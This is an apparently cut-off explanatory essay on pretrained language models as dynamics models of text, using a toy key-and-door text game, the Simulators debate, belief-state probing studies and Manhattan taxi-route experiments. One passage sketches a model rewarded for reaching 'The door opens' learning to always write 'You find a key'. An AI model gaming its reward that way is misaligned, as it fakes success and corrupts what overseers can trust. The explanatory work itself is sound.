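# Pretrained language models as dynamics models of text

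## What are a dynamics model, a policy and a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. A dynamics model takes a situation and an action and assigns a probability to each situation that could follow. The two ideas developed separately. Control engineers have long estimated the dynamics of machines from recorded measurements, which they call system identification. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) surveys how researchers adopted this task for programs that plan. Language modelling dates from the late 1940s, when Claude Shannon formalised the prediction of upcoming text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes his guessing game, in which a player guesses a passage letter by letter and learns the right letter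 after each mistake.

Much text records what people or programs did and what happened as a result, such as game logs, terminal sessions, conversations and stories. To predict such text well, a language model has to predict the consequences of actions, among other things. How far this makes it a dynamics model depends on some definitions from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies programs that learn from rewards which actions to choose.

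### A game with a hidden key

In a text game such as *Zork* (1980), the computer describes a scene in words, the player types a command, and the computer prints what happened. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) built *TextWorld*, which generates such games for research, and they describe the games in terms of reinforcement learning.

A much smaller game than *Zork* is enough to show what the terms mean. The player stands on a porch before a locked door, with a mat and a vase nearby. At the start of each game the computer places a key under the mat or in the vase, with equal probability. Looking in the right place puts the key in the player's hand, and the door opens only for a player who has the key. Here is the transcript of one game:

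```
You are on a porch. There is a locked door, a mat and a vase.
> look under mat
There is nothing under the mat.
> look in vase
You find a key.
> open door
The door opens.
```

The player typed the lines that start with ">", and the other lines are the game's replies. A step-by-step record like this is called a trajectory.

The *state* of the game is everything about the situation that affects its future. Here, the state is where the key is (under the mat, in the vase or in the player's hand) and whether the door is open. An *action* is a command. The *dynamics* are the probabilities P(s'|s, a) of each next state s', given the current state s and the action a. If the key is in the vase and the player types "look in vase", the next state has the key in the player's hand with probability 1. If the player types "open door", the state doesn't change. In other games, the next state can depend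 on chance. Côté and colleagues give the example of a climb that succeeds 75% of the time and otherwise ends in a fall.

Someone who did not know the rules could estimate these probabilities by counting. Moerland and colleagues give the formula for the simplest case:

P(s'|s, a) = n(s, a, s') / n(s, a)

where n(s, a, s') is the number of times that action a in state s led to s', and n(s, a) is the number of times anyone took action a in state s. A hundred recorded climbs with 75 successes give an estimate of 0.75. The table of counts grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the state, so for anything larger than a toy, researchers fit a neural network, which can also carry over what it has learned from one state to similar ones.

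A *reward* is a number that the player receives at each step, say 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and many researchers multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation, written π(a|s). A player who begins with the mat in seven games out of ten has a policy, and so does a program that always begins with the vase. Changing the player can change the policy but not the dynamics, which are part of the game.

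Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### When the player sees only part of the state

The player of the key game does not see the state. The opening line is the same whether the key is under the mat or in the vase, and the player has to rely on the game's replies. These replies are *observations*, the part of the state that the game shows. Côté and colleagues treat all text games this way, as partially observable Markov decision processes.

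The latest observation is then no longer enough to act on. A player who faces a locked chest, to take an example from Côté and colleagues, needs to remember whether a key turned up some rooms ago. So the policy has to work from the history, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes as

h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

with o for observations and a for actions. The policy becomes π(a_t|h_t). A dynamics model that has only observations to learn from also has to use the history, and it gives P(o_{t+1}|h_t, a_t), the probability of the next observation given everything so far and the action just taken.

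The history can be summarized as a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state given what the player has observed so far. At the start of the key game, the belief state is ½ for the mat and ½ for the vase. If the player types "look under mat", the reply "You find a key" therefore has probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A reply that nothing is there would be certain if the key were in the vase and impossible if it were under the mat, so by Bayes' rule it would move the belief state to 0 for the mat and 1 for the vase. "Look in vase" would then produce the key with probability 1, up from ½ at the start of the game. The probability changes because the player has learned more about which state the game is in, while the rules of the game stay the same.

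### Choosing actions with a dynamics model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a dynamics model from experience, uses it to predict what would follow from each action it might take, and takes the action with the best predicted outcome. Suppose an agent has looked under the mat, found nothing, and has two commands left. The model predicts that "look in vase" and then "open door" leads to an open door and a return of 1, while a second look under the mat and then "open door" leads to a return of 0, so the agent looks in the vase. Zhu explains that in practice an agent often carries out only the first action of its plan and plans again after the real observation, so that errors in the model have less time to build up. Moerland and colleagues define a model by the kind of access it gives. An agent can query a model about any state and any action, in any order, and can return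 to a state to try another action, whereas the real game moves on after every command. *Model-free* methods learn a policy, or an estimate of future reward, directly from experience, without a dynamics model. A learned dynamics model that an agent uses, or could use, to choose actions is a *world model*, although Zhu notes that researchers also use the term for video generators and several other kinds of system.

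### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any sequence of tokens so far, it gives a probability distribution over the token that comes next. Those distributions are enough to give a probability to a whole text, by the chain rule of probability:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1) × P(x_2|x_1) × … × P(x_n|x_1, …, x_{n−1})

The chain rule holds for any text, however it was produced. It also works for units larger than tokens, such as the lines of a transcript. Suppose that 70% of players look under the mat first, and that 95% of players who have just found the key try the door next. Then, given the opening description, the probability of the four lines "> look under mat", "You find a key.", "> open door" and "The door opens." is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 1, or about 0.33.

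To train the model, developers run it over an enormous amount of text and penalise it at every position. The penalty is the *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text begins "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. At each position, the model receives the true preceding text regardless of what it predicted, so during pretraining it never continues from its own mistakes.

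In the long run, a model has the lowest average log loss when its probabilities match the true frequencies. After a first "look under mat", half of the transcripts continue with "You find a key." and half with "There is nothing under the mat.", so nearly all the uncertainty is in the first word of the reply. A model that gives "You" and "There" a probability of ½ each has an average loss of 0.69 at that word. A model that gives "You" 0.9 and "There" 0.1 does better on half of the transcripts but much worse on the other half, and its average loss is 1.20. Enough training on enough transcripts therefore pushes the model towards ½, which is also the probability given by the belief state, although its training never specifies that there is a hidden key or that the game has states.

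A trained model can also produce text. A program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Applying a model repeatedly to its own output in this way gives a *rollout*. For the key game, a rollout is an invented transcript of both commands and replies.

Users often adjust the probabilities before sampling, using a setting called temperature that sharpens or flattens the distribution. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A low temperature often makes for better prose, but it distorts a simulation. If a model has correctly learned that a climb succeeds 75% of the time, and the outcome depends on a single token with two options, then at a temperature of 0.5 the climb will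 succeed in 90% of its rollouts.

### Base models and post-trained models

Everything so far describes a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text. Base models can be awkward to use. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a case in which an early GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, since such requests often come in lists.

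Developers turn a base model into an assistant or an agent by further training, which Jurafsky and Martin call *post-training*. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of instructions with good responses. This stage still uses next-token prediction and log loss, but only on the tokens of the response, with the instruction as context. The model then trains on preferences, using pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked the better one. Many models then go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

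### One objective for commands and replies

A base model trained on transcripts of the key game learns to predict every token, whether a player typed it or the game printed it. For the four-line transcript above, a perfectly trained model has a total loss of about 1.10, of which 0.41 comes from the two commands and 0.69 from the two replies. The model lowers its loss on commands by learning what players tend to do, and on replies by learning how the game responds. It uses the same weights for both, and the training procedure adds the two losses together without distinguishing commands from replies. Sequence models such as the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) build on the same idea of treating a trajectory as a sequence to predict, but also learn from recorded rewards.

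Zhu describes the general case, in which a trajectory is written as text with alternating observations and actions. Next-token prediction then trains two conditional distributions at once, a policy π(a_t|h_t) and a dynamics model P(o_{t+1}|h_t, a_t). The policy here is a mixture of the policies of everyone who produced the transcripts, which researchers call the *behaviour policy*. Zhu cautions that a model that generates plausible sequences may still predict the effects of an action inaccurately, especially if the action is unfamiliar or the prediction covers many steps. The clean separation of policy from dynamics also assumes that the players knew no more about the key than the transcript shows.

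Developers who train language models as agents usually separate the two kinds of token. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), by Lu, Lin and colleagues, describes a log loss on actions, weighted by how well each action turned out, and a plain log loss on the next observation. Standard reinforcement learning uses only the first. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), makes this a firm rule, arguing that it makes no sense to reward or punish the model for the environment's tokens, which it did not write. This is right about rewards but less convincing as an objection to the plain log loss, which trains only prediction and is how the base model learned about environments in the first place. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), by Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, tested the convention on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which the computer's output made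 up about 45% of the tokens. Training only on the agent's tokens left the model worse at predicting terminal output than the base model. Evidently, a single network can get worse at one kind of token while it gets better at the other.

In the key game, the ">" sign marks the boundary between the player and the game. Most text has no such marker. In a novel, for example, one author writes both what the characters do and what happens to them. The boundary can also be drawn elsewhere. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats the text so far as the state and each new token as an action. The dynamics then consist only of appending the token, and everything the model has learned counts as policy. On Zhu's account, the same trained network also contains a model of the game. Which parts of such a network are dynamics, and which are policy?

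## In what sense does next-token prediction give text a dynamics?

The same network, with the same probabilities, can be a dynamics model or a policy, depending on what one counts as a state and an action. Researchers have used at least three conventions. In one, the whole text is the state and there are no actions. In another, every token is an action. In a third, some stretches of text are actions and the rest are observations.

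### The whole text as the state

Suppose a model has learned from many transcripts of the key game, and the text so far is the opening description followed by "> look". The model gives "under" a probability of 0.7 and "in" a probability of 0.3, because players typed them at those rates. A few tokens later the text ends with "> look under mat", and the model gives "You" and "There" a probability of ½ each. If the state is the whole text so far, both steps are the same kind of event, in which the text changes at random into a text one token longer. This description has no separate player who acts, so the model is the entire dynamics.

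In early 2023, members of a research seminar gave this picture a formal vocabulary, which they called semiotic physics (the physics of signs). It has three parts:

- The *transition rule* θ gives, for any text s, a probability distribution over the next token.
- The *sampling procedure* φ picks one token, φ(s), from those that have a positive probability under θ.
- The *evolution operator* ψ appends that token to the text, so that ψ(s) = sφ(s).

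Applying ψ repeatedly produces a rollout. The network supplies only θ. Settings such as temperature belong to φ and can greatly change the results. For example, if φ always picks the most probable token, every rollout of the key game begins at the mat.

The group's main example was a coin. They had an OpenAI model called ada generate sequences of flips, written as 0 and 1, and set the probability of every other token to zero. A fair coin has no memory, so any sequence of n flips has a probability of 2^−n. The sequences from ada ended in 0 much more often than in 1, and the probability of the most likely sequence, a row of zeros, fell far more slowly than 2^−n as n grew. After four or five identical tokens, the model gave a high probability to the same token again. This makes ada a poor simulation of a coin, but few rows of zeros in ordinary text record coin flips, so ada may have been predicting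 its training text quite well.

The group also tried to prove general laws, with mixed success. They first stated that the probability of a sequence shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. Readers pointed out that this fails if repetition approaches certainty quickly enough. For example, if the chance of another zero after n zeros is 1 − 1/n^1.001, an endless row of zeros keeps a positive probability. The group then added a condition that rules out such cases. They also proposed that the total probability of getting from one token to another shrinks at the same exponential rate as the probability of the most likely route. That fits ada's coin, where one route dominates, but it fails for a fair coin, which ends in 0 half the time however long the sequence is.

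Semiotic physics calls each token a state, and several readers objected that a token is too small. Someone writing out the digits of π can't tell from a 1 alone which digit comes next. The group answered that in some physical systems the next position also depends on earlier positions, and physicists can still call the current position the state. The disagreement is partly about how to define "state". But if the state is everything that affects the future, it has to be the whole text, or as much of it as the model can take in.

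Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) made this version exact in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, where they proved that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the sequences of up to K tokens. Each step adds a token at the end and, once the window is full, drops the token at the beginning. Their demonstration model had two tokens and a window of three, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. In the key game, two transcripts that differ only in lines that have left the window are the same state. Once the line "There is nothing under the mat." has left the window, the model may later write that a key is there.

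The same paper proves that, in a long enough rollout, the probability of each state settles at a value that does not depend on the prompt. Its demonstration model took about 300 steps to settle at a temperature of 1 and 30 at a temperature of 2, but had not settled after a million steps at 0.2. The guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability of getting from any full window to any other. For a large model, that probability is so small that the theorem has little bearing on rollouts anyone would run.

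Being a Markov chain is a weak property. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out, in the discussion of his *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023), that any random process becomes Markov if the state includes the entire history. Charlie Steiner, another participant, mostly agreed, and said that any interesting structure has to come from imitating training text that has such structure. In the key game, that structure is in the probabilities θ assigns, such as the ½ for "You".

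### Each token as an action

Reinforcement learning needs actions to reward, and researchers who apply it to language models often count each token as one, as *From Tokens to States* does. For a text s and a next token a, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the dynamics as

f(s, a) = s|a

where the bar means that a goes on the end of s. All the randomness lies in the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. This remains a standard definition, and *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) also uses it.

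Rafailov and colleagues went further and showed that any language model is an optimal policy for some reward function. Their argument uses a Q-function, which gives the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. In a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, the best policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β), with V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a) / β)

where β sets how much randomness is worth. A language model converts its raw scores for tokens into probabilities by the same formula, so one can read the scores as Q-values. With β = 1, the probabilities of 0.7 for "under" and 0.3 for "in" correspond to Q-values that differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. "You" and "There" have equal Q-values, as if finding the key were worth no more than finding nothing. No player of the game has that reward function. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that the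 implied rewards may be badly behaved. Calling a model optimal says little if one can choose the reward afterwards.

Counting every token as an action suits a model that writes an essay or a proof alone. In the key game, it makes the game's reply "You find a key." one of the model's choices. Suppose developers have the model write both sides and reward it whenever the transcript reaches "The door opens." The easiest way to earn the reward is to always write "You find a key." after the first look. Training would then raise the probability of that reply from ½ to nearly 1, making the model worse at predicting the game.

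Developers avoid this by having a real environment write the replies. The environment's text then changes the state as well as the model's tokens, and *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that the transitions are no longer deterministic. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a practical problem with this. The state grows by one token at a time within a response, but a whole block of text arrives from outside between responses. The critic, a network that estimates future reward, has to fit both patterns and tends towards an average of the two. Li and colleagues therefore treated each complete response as a single action, and they report better results on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle.

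### Turns as actions and observations

Treating a whole turn as one action also matches how environments work. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a *TextWorld* game as its example, points out that such environments execute a command only when it is complete. In the key game, typing "open" does nothing until the player finishes the line. With turns as the unit, the state is again the hidden situation in the game, commands are actions and the game's replies are observations. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) uses tokens as actions for models that reason alone and turns as actions for agents that interact with an environment.

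The table shows how the two probabilities from the key game change their role.

| | Whole text as state | Each token an action | Turns as actions and observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | the text so far | the text so far | where the key is and whether the door is open |
| Action | none | the next token | the player's command |
| Dynamics | draw a token and append it | append the chosen token | the game's response |
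| 0.7 for "under" | dynamics | policy | policy |
| ½ for "You" | dynamics | policy | dynamics |

In practice, the program that runs the network determines whether it serves as the game or as a player. The network serves as the game if the program lets it write a reply, stops it at the next ">" and waits for a person to type. It serves as a player if the program lets it write a command and sends that command to the real game.

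Some developers now train models only to predict observations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts the next observation from the history and an action, in seven domains. For example, it predicts the error message that a Python script will produce, or the screen that will appear after a tap on an Android phone. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains one set of weights both to predict next states and to choose actions, using the first task as preparation for the second.

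Zhu adds inverse dynamics, the probability of an action given the situations before and after it. If a locked door is now open and the player had the key, the missing command was almost certainly "open door". Policy, dynamics and inverse dynamics are all conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and observations. Next-token prediction can train any of them, depending on what the preceding text contains.

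### The Simulators thesis

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus made an influential case for seeing base models as a kind of dynamics. Janus calls log loss the simulation objective because a model that minimised it perfectly would produce rollouts that nobody could tell from its training text. Reinforcement learning judges actions by their consequences, whereas a base model's own samples play no part in its training, so nothing rewards it for steering a text towards something easier to predict.

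The essay then distinguishes the rule, which janus calls the simulator, from the characters it generates, which janus calls simulacra. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics. A student who fails an exam obeys those laws throughout, but we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws. Similarly, one network can generate a player who goes straight to the vase and another who tries the locked door five times. The second player's incompetence is a fact about that character in that transcript. On this view, asking whether the network itself wants the door open is a confusion. janus argues that a good predictor can generate characters with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power.

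janus also argues that the skill of the people who wrote the training text does not set that limit. What the model learns is what follows what, and under which conditions. Suppose that some players find the key and then wander off, while others start with the key and open the door. No player has done both, but a model that has learned each step could generate a transcript in which somebody does. (janus cites the Decision Transformer as evidence.) This is plausible, but the objective does not guarantee it. Log loss puts no constraint on combinations that never occur in the training text, and two models with the same loss can treat them differently.

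In a comment on *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, one reader lists several of the essay's many critics, including Habryka and Turner. Habryka called the core thesis wrong. Turner credited the essay with exposing a large gap in earlier speculation but thought that talk of simulation often gives a false sense of understanding.

### What the text leaves out

A text describes only part of a situation. A story about a princess may never mention the colour of her dress. Computer logs are also incomplete. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state but may print nothing informative.

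Greenblatt concluded that "simulation" is the wrong word. He gave a model the start of a news item in which the American politician John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimated that the model assigned about a 90% probability to the item being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model had little basis for identifying which of the paper's writers wrote it, or when. Its prediction has to cover all the authors and dates that fit the text, so it does not correspond to any single simulated world. A reader replied that he had always understood the essay as describing a distribution over worlds that narrows as the text supplies more information. Greenblatt accepted that as a reading of janus but still thought the word "simulation" was misleading. In the terms of the key game, the text gives a belief state rather than a state.

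The real game hides the key before the first command, but in a model's rollout the text does not settle where the key is until the model samples the first word of a reply. A perfect model still produces every transcript with the right probability, so a player who goes through the game once cannot tell the difference. If the player looks under the mat, restores a saved game and looks again, the real game gives the same reply, whereas two samples from the model, starting from the same text, disagree half of the time. An agent that wanted to compare several commands in the same hidden state would first have to put that state into the text, for example by adding a line that gives the key's location.

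### Text order and event order

Unlike a game log, much text does not list events in the order they happen. Novels contain flashbacks and jump from one character to another. News reports often begin with the outcome. A model trained on such text learns to predict what comes next on the page, which may describe an earlier event.

In the key game, for example, suppose that a player gets one look and then tries the door. The key is under the mat in half of all games, whatever the players' habits are. Suppose also that the players write diaries that begin with the outcome: "The door opened. The key was under the mat." If 70% of players look under the mat, 35% of all games end with an open door and a key from the mat, and 15% end with an open door and a key from the vase. The key was therefore under the mat in 35 out of every 50 diaries that begin with an open door, so a well-trained model gives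 the mat a probability of 0.7. This is the correct prediction for a diary, but it depends on the players' habits as well as the rules of the game, so it would change if those habits changed.

Reversed order can also make prediction far harder than writing. Habryka borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a web page lists a cryptographic hash and then the text that produced it. A computer can easily calculate a hash from a text but cannot feasibly recover the text from the hash. The writer started with the text, calculated the hash, and put the hash first on the page. To predict the text, a model would have to recover it from the hash. Simulating the writer from the hash onwards would not help, because the writer never had to work out the text from the hash.

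Defenders of the essay can correctly reply that the chain rule works in any order, so the probability of the next token is well defined for diaries and hashes too. But "time" in this kind of dynamics is then a position in a document. It matches time in the world only for text such as logs and conversations, which people or programs write as events occur.

### Good predictions and bad rollouts

Beth Barnes raised a different problem in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. A model predicts what would come next if the text were in its training data, which may not be what would happen in the world. If the prompt describes an experiment too expensive for anyone to have run, the most likely continuation is a made-up result. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* gives a similar example, in which a model was asked to write as characters known for their honesty and review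 films that do not exist. The model invented reviews, which is a poor simulation because an honest character would admit to never having heard of the film. An invented review is still a reasonable prediction of text, because published reviews are nearly always written by people who have seen the film.

A model can have a low loss on single tokens and still produce bad rollouts. Greenblatt imagines adding to a good model a new token that never occurs in real text. The model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step until it appears, then repeats it forever. On real text the change raises the loss by only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, per token. But a rollout of 1,000 tokens will contain the new token with a probability of 1 − 0.99^1000, or 0.99996, and everything after it is worthless. The example is artificial, but Greenblatt notes that real models often fall into repetitive loops that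 are very rare in human text, as ada did with its zeros. Barnes likewise expected long rollouts to drift as errors built up. A model with perfect probabilities would not have this problem, and janus's claim about indistinguishable rollouts is true of such a model.

### A law of inputs and outputs

In his main objection, Habryka doubted that the network internally finds the next token by moving a simulated writer forward in time. An actor playing a historical figure also thinks about the period, notices which scenes will be difficult and solves problems out of character, and a network might work just as indirectly. Steiner replied that the essay makes no such claim. In his version, the simulation is the process of sampling, the state is the text, and the network supplies the rule that takes one text to the next, however it computes that rule. *lenses metaphors and meaning* similarly describes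 the simulator view as a top-down analysis, which people test by looking at a system's external behaviour.

Habryka then asked what use such a modest claim is, since AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, also moves through possible games state by state, and calling it a simulator explains nothing. Steiner answered that the two are trained differently. Given the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero would not continue as Carlsen would, because its training rewards only strong moves, whereas a model trained to predict games would try to continue in his style. Steiner's answer seems right, and it suggests a claim that survives the objections. A language model together with a sampling procedure defines a law for how text continues, and training pushes that law towards the frequencies in the training text. If the text is a log of commands and replies,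 part of the law is a dynamics model of whatever wrote the replies.

Very different mechanisms can implement the same law. One program for the key game might store the possible locations of the key and update them after every reply. Another might look up the text so far in a table of counts from old transcripts. Both would give the same probabilities. A table of counts would not work for a large model, though. Zekri and colleagues calculate that the transition matrix of GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has about 10^9632 nonzero entries, while GPT-3's training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that grammar and sense rule out most of the possible token sequences, but the number that remain still grows exponentially with the length of the window. Almost none of the long texts that such a model continues were in its training text, so it has to compute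 its probabilities from something much more compact than a record of past texts.

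## How much of the situation behind the text must the model track?

If a hidden state produced a transcript, a model needs only the belief state to predict the rest. Two transcripts that lead to the same belief state have the same probabilities for everything that follows, so nothing else in them can improve the prediction.

A noisier version of the key game shows how a belief state changes. Suppose that looking no longer puts the key in the player's hand. The game only prints a report, "You see a key" or "Nothing there", and each report is wrong one time in ten. The player tosses a coin to decide where to look, so that the choice is no evidence of where the key is. The coin picks the mat, and the game prints "Nothing there". The probability of all this is

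- ½ × ½ × 0.1 = 0.025 if the key is under the mat, and
- ½ × ½ × 0.9 = 0.225 if it is in the vase.

The new probability of the mat is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.225) = 0.1. The second ½ in each product comes from the coin and cancels out.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write this step for any hidden Markov model, which is a process with a hidden state that changes at random and emits a token at each step:

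b' = b T(x) / (the sum of the entries of b T(x))

Here b lists the probability of each hidden state, and T(x) is a table giving the probability of emitting x while moving from one state to another. In the key game, the key doesn't move, so the table for "Nothing there" has 0.1 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

If the player looks under the mat again, a second "Nothing there" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. A model that ignored the first report would give it 0.5, and its average loss on the second report would be 0.69 instead of 0.47. The best predictor therefore has to use the first report.

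The model does not have to store the belief state itself. If the second report is "You see a key", the two reports cancel and the probability of the mat returns to ½. The probability depends only on how many more reports favour the mat than the vase, so a model could store that difference instead. It could also store nothing and recount the reports every time. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at earlier tokens whenever it needs them. Next-token training therefore does not guarantee that a transformer will compress the past into a belief state.

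A model must also track more than the probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues describe a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If an observer who doesn't know where the cycle began sees "01", the next digit must be the random one, and the digit after that must be 0. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is 0 only a quarter of the time. A model that kept only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish these cases and would have a higher loss one step later.

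### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent belief states in a form that a simple method can read. They trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models and calculated the correct belief state for every input. They then fitted a linear probe, a regression that estimates the belief state from the network's activations (the numbers it computes at each token).

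Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states are points that form a fractal within a triangle. Using the probe, the researchers found a plane in the 64-dimensional activations on which the points formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states, the pattern collapsed to a point.

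The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because in Mess3 one can calculate the belief state from the next-token probabilities. A network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same picture. The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the network's representations with distances between the correct belief states, and found an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit). For distances between next-token probabilities, R² was 0.31. The probe needed activations from all the layers together, since no single layer held the whole belief state.

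These processes had at most five hidden states, and the experiment did not show how a network updates its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied these updates in transformers trained on Mess3. Bayes' rule processes tokens one after another, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes them in parallel. The researchers found that attention starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on distant ones. A later part of the network then turns the sum into something close to the correct belief state. This second stage is necessary because the sum may not be a valid probability. In the key game, one "Nothing there" lowers the probability of the mat from ½ to 0.1, a correction of −0.4. Adding two such corrections to ½ gives −0.3, but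 the correct answer is about 0.012.

Realistic text also has far too many possible hidden states for a network to store a probability for each one. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes a more compact representation for cases where the hidden state consists of independent parts. Ten independent yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, but a network can represent the probability of each fact along a separate direction, which takes ten dimensions.

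*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them new. The language models received no further training and had to work out each process from the prompt. Linear probes of their activations recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the encoded belief with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to match. However, the predictions of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, so the activations seem to contain more information than the output uses. The researchers had also selected processes that the language models could predict well.

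Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, put a known hidden variable into English prose. One language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A second model, with 110 million parameters, then learned from the text alone. A probe of this model identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole procedure. The probe's R² for the belief state was 0.49. A control model, trained on text that jumped between directions in any order, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction in the recent words, and only a little from knowing which direction tends to follow which.

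### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can also predict the next token very well and still lose track of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 does not track the state at all. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, the program still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two positions may differ only in which moves become legal hundreds of moves later.

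Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They trained transformers from scratch on routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as N or SW. One training set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances, and the third contained random walks. All three models predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in at least 91% of cases.

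Vafa and colleagues then took pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model that tracks the state should accept the same continuations after both. The compression score in the table is the share of pairs for which the model did so. In a separate test, they had the models generate routes but sometimes replaced the chosen turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached.

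| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes average about 40 tokens, so with detours at 1% of turns, about a third of rides would include one. Since 31% of rides failed, a single detour apparently ruined most of the rides that had one. Training explains much of this. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so no training route showed how to recover from one, and log loss never penalised the model's predictions there. The compression failures are harder to explain this way, because the shortest path from an intersection to a destination does not depend on where the ride began.

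Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that the random-walk model generated. The map had some streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass above the rest of the city. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's activations and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the activations that the taxi was there. They also edited the taxi's encoded position. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the model then usually chose the correct turn for the new location.

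According to the researchers, the model represents the map well but sometimes loses track of the current position. The codes for different intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens late in a ride if the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in the researchers' own detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

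This is a convincing defence of the random-walk model, although more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. It does not extend to the model trained on shortest paths, where the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. The two failures involve different parts of a dynamics model. The random-walk model has mostly learned how each turn changes the taxi's position, but its estimate of the current position can be wrong. The shortest-path model has not learned the map well enough.

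### Orbits without gravity

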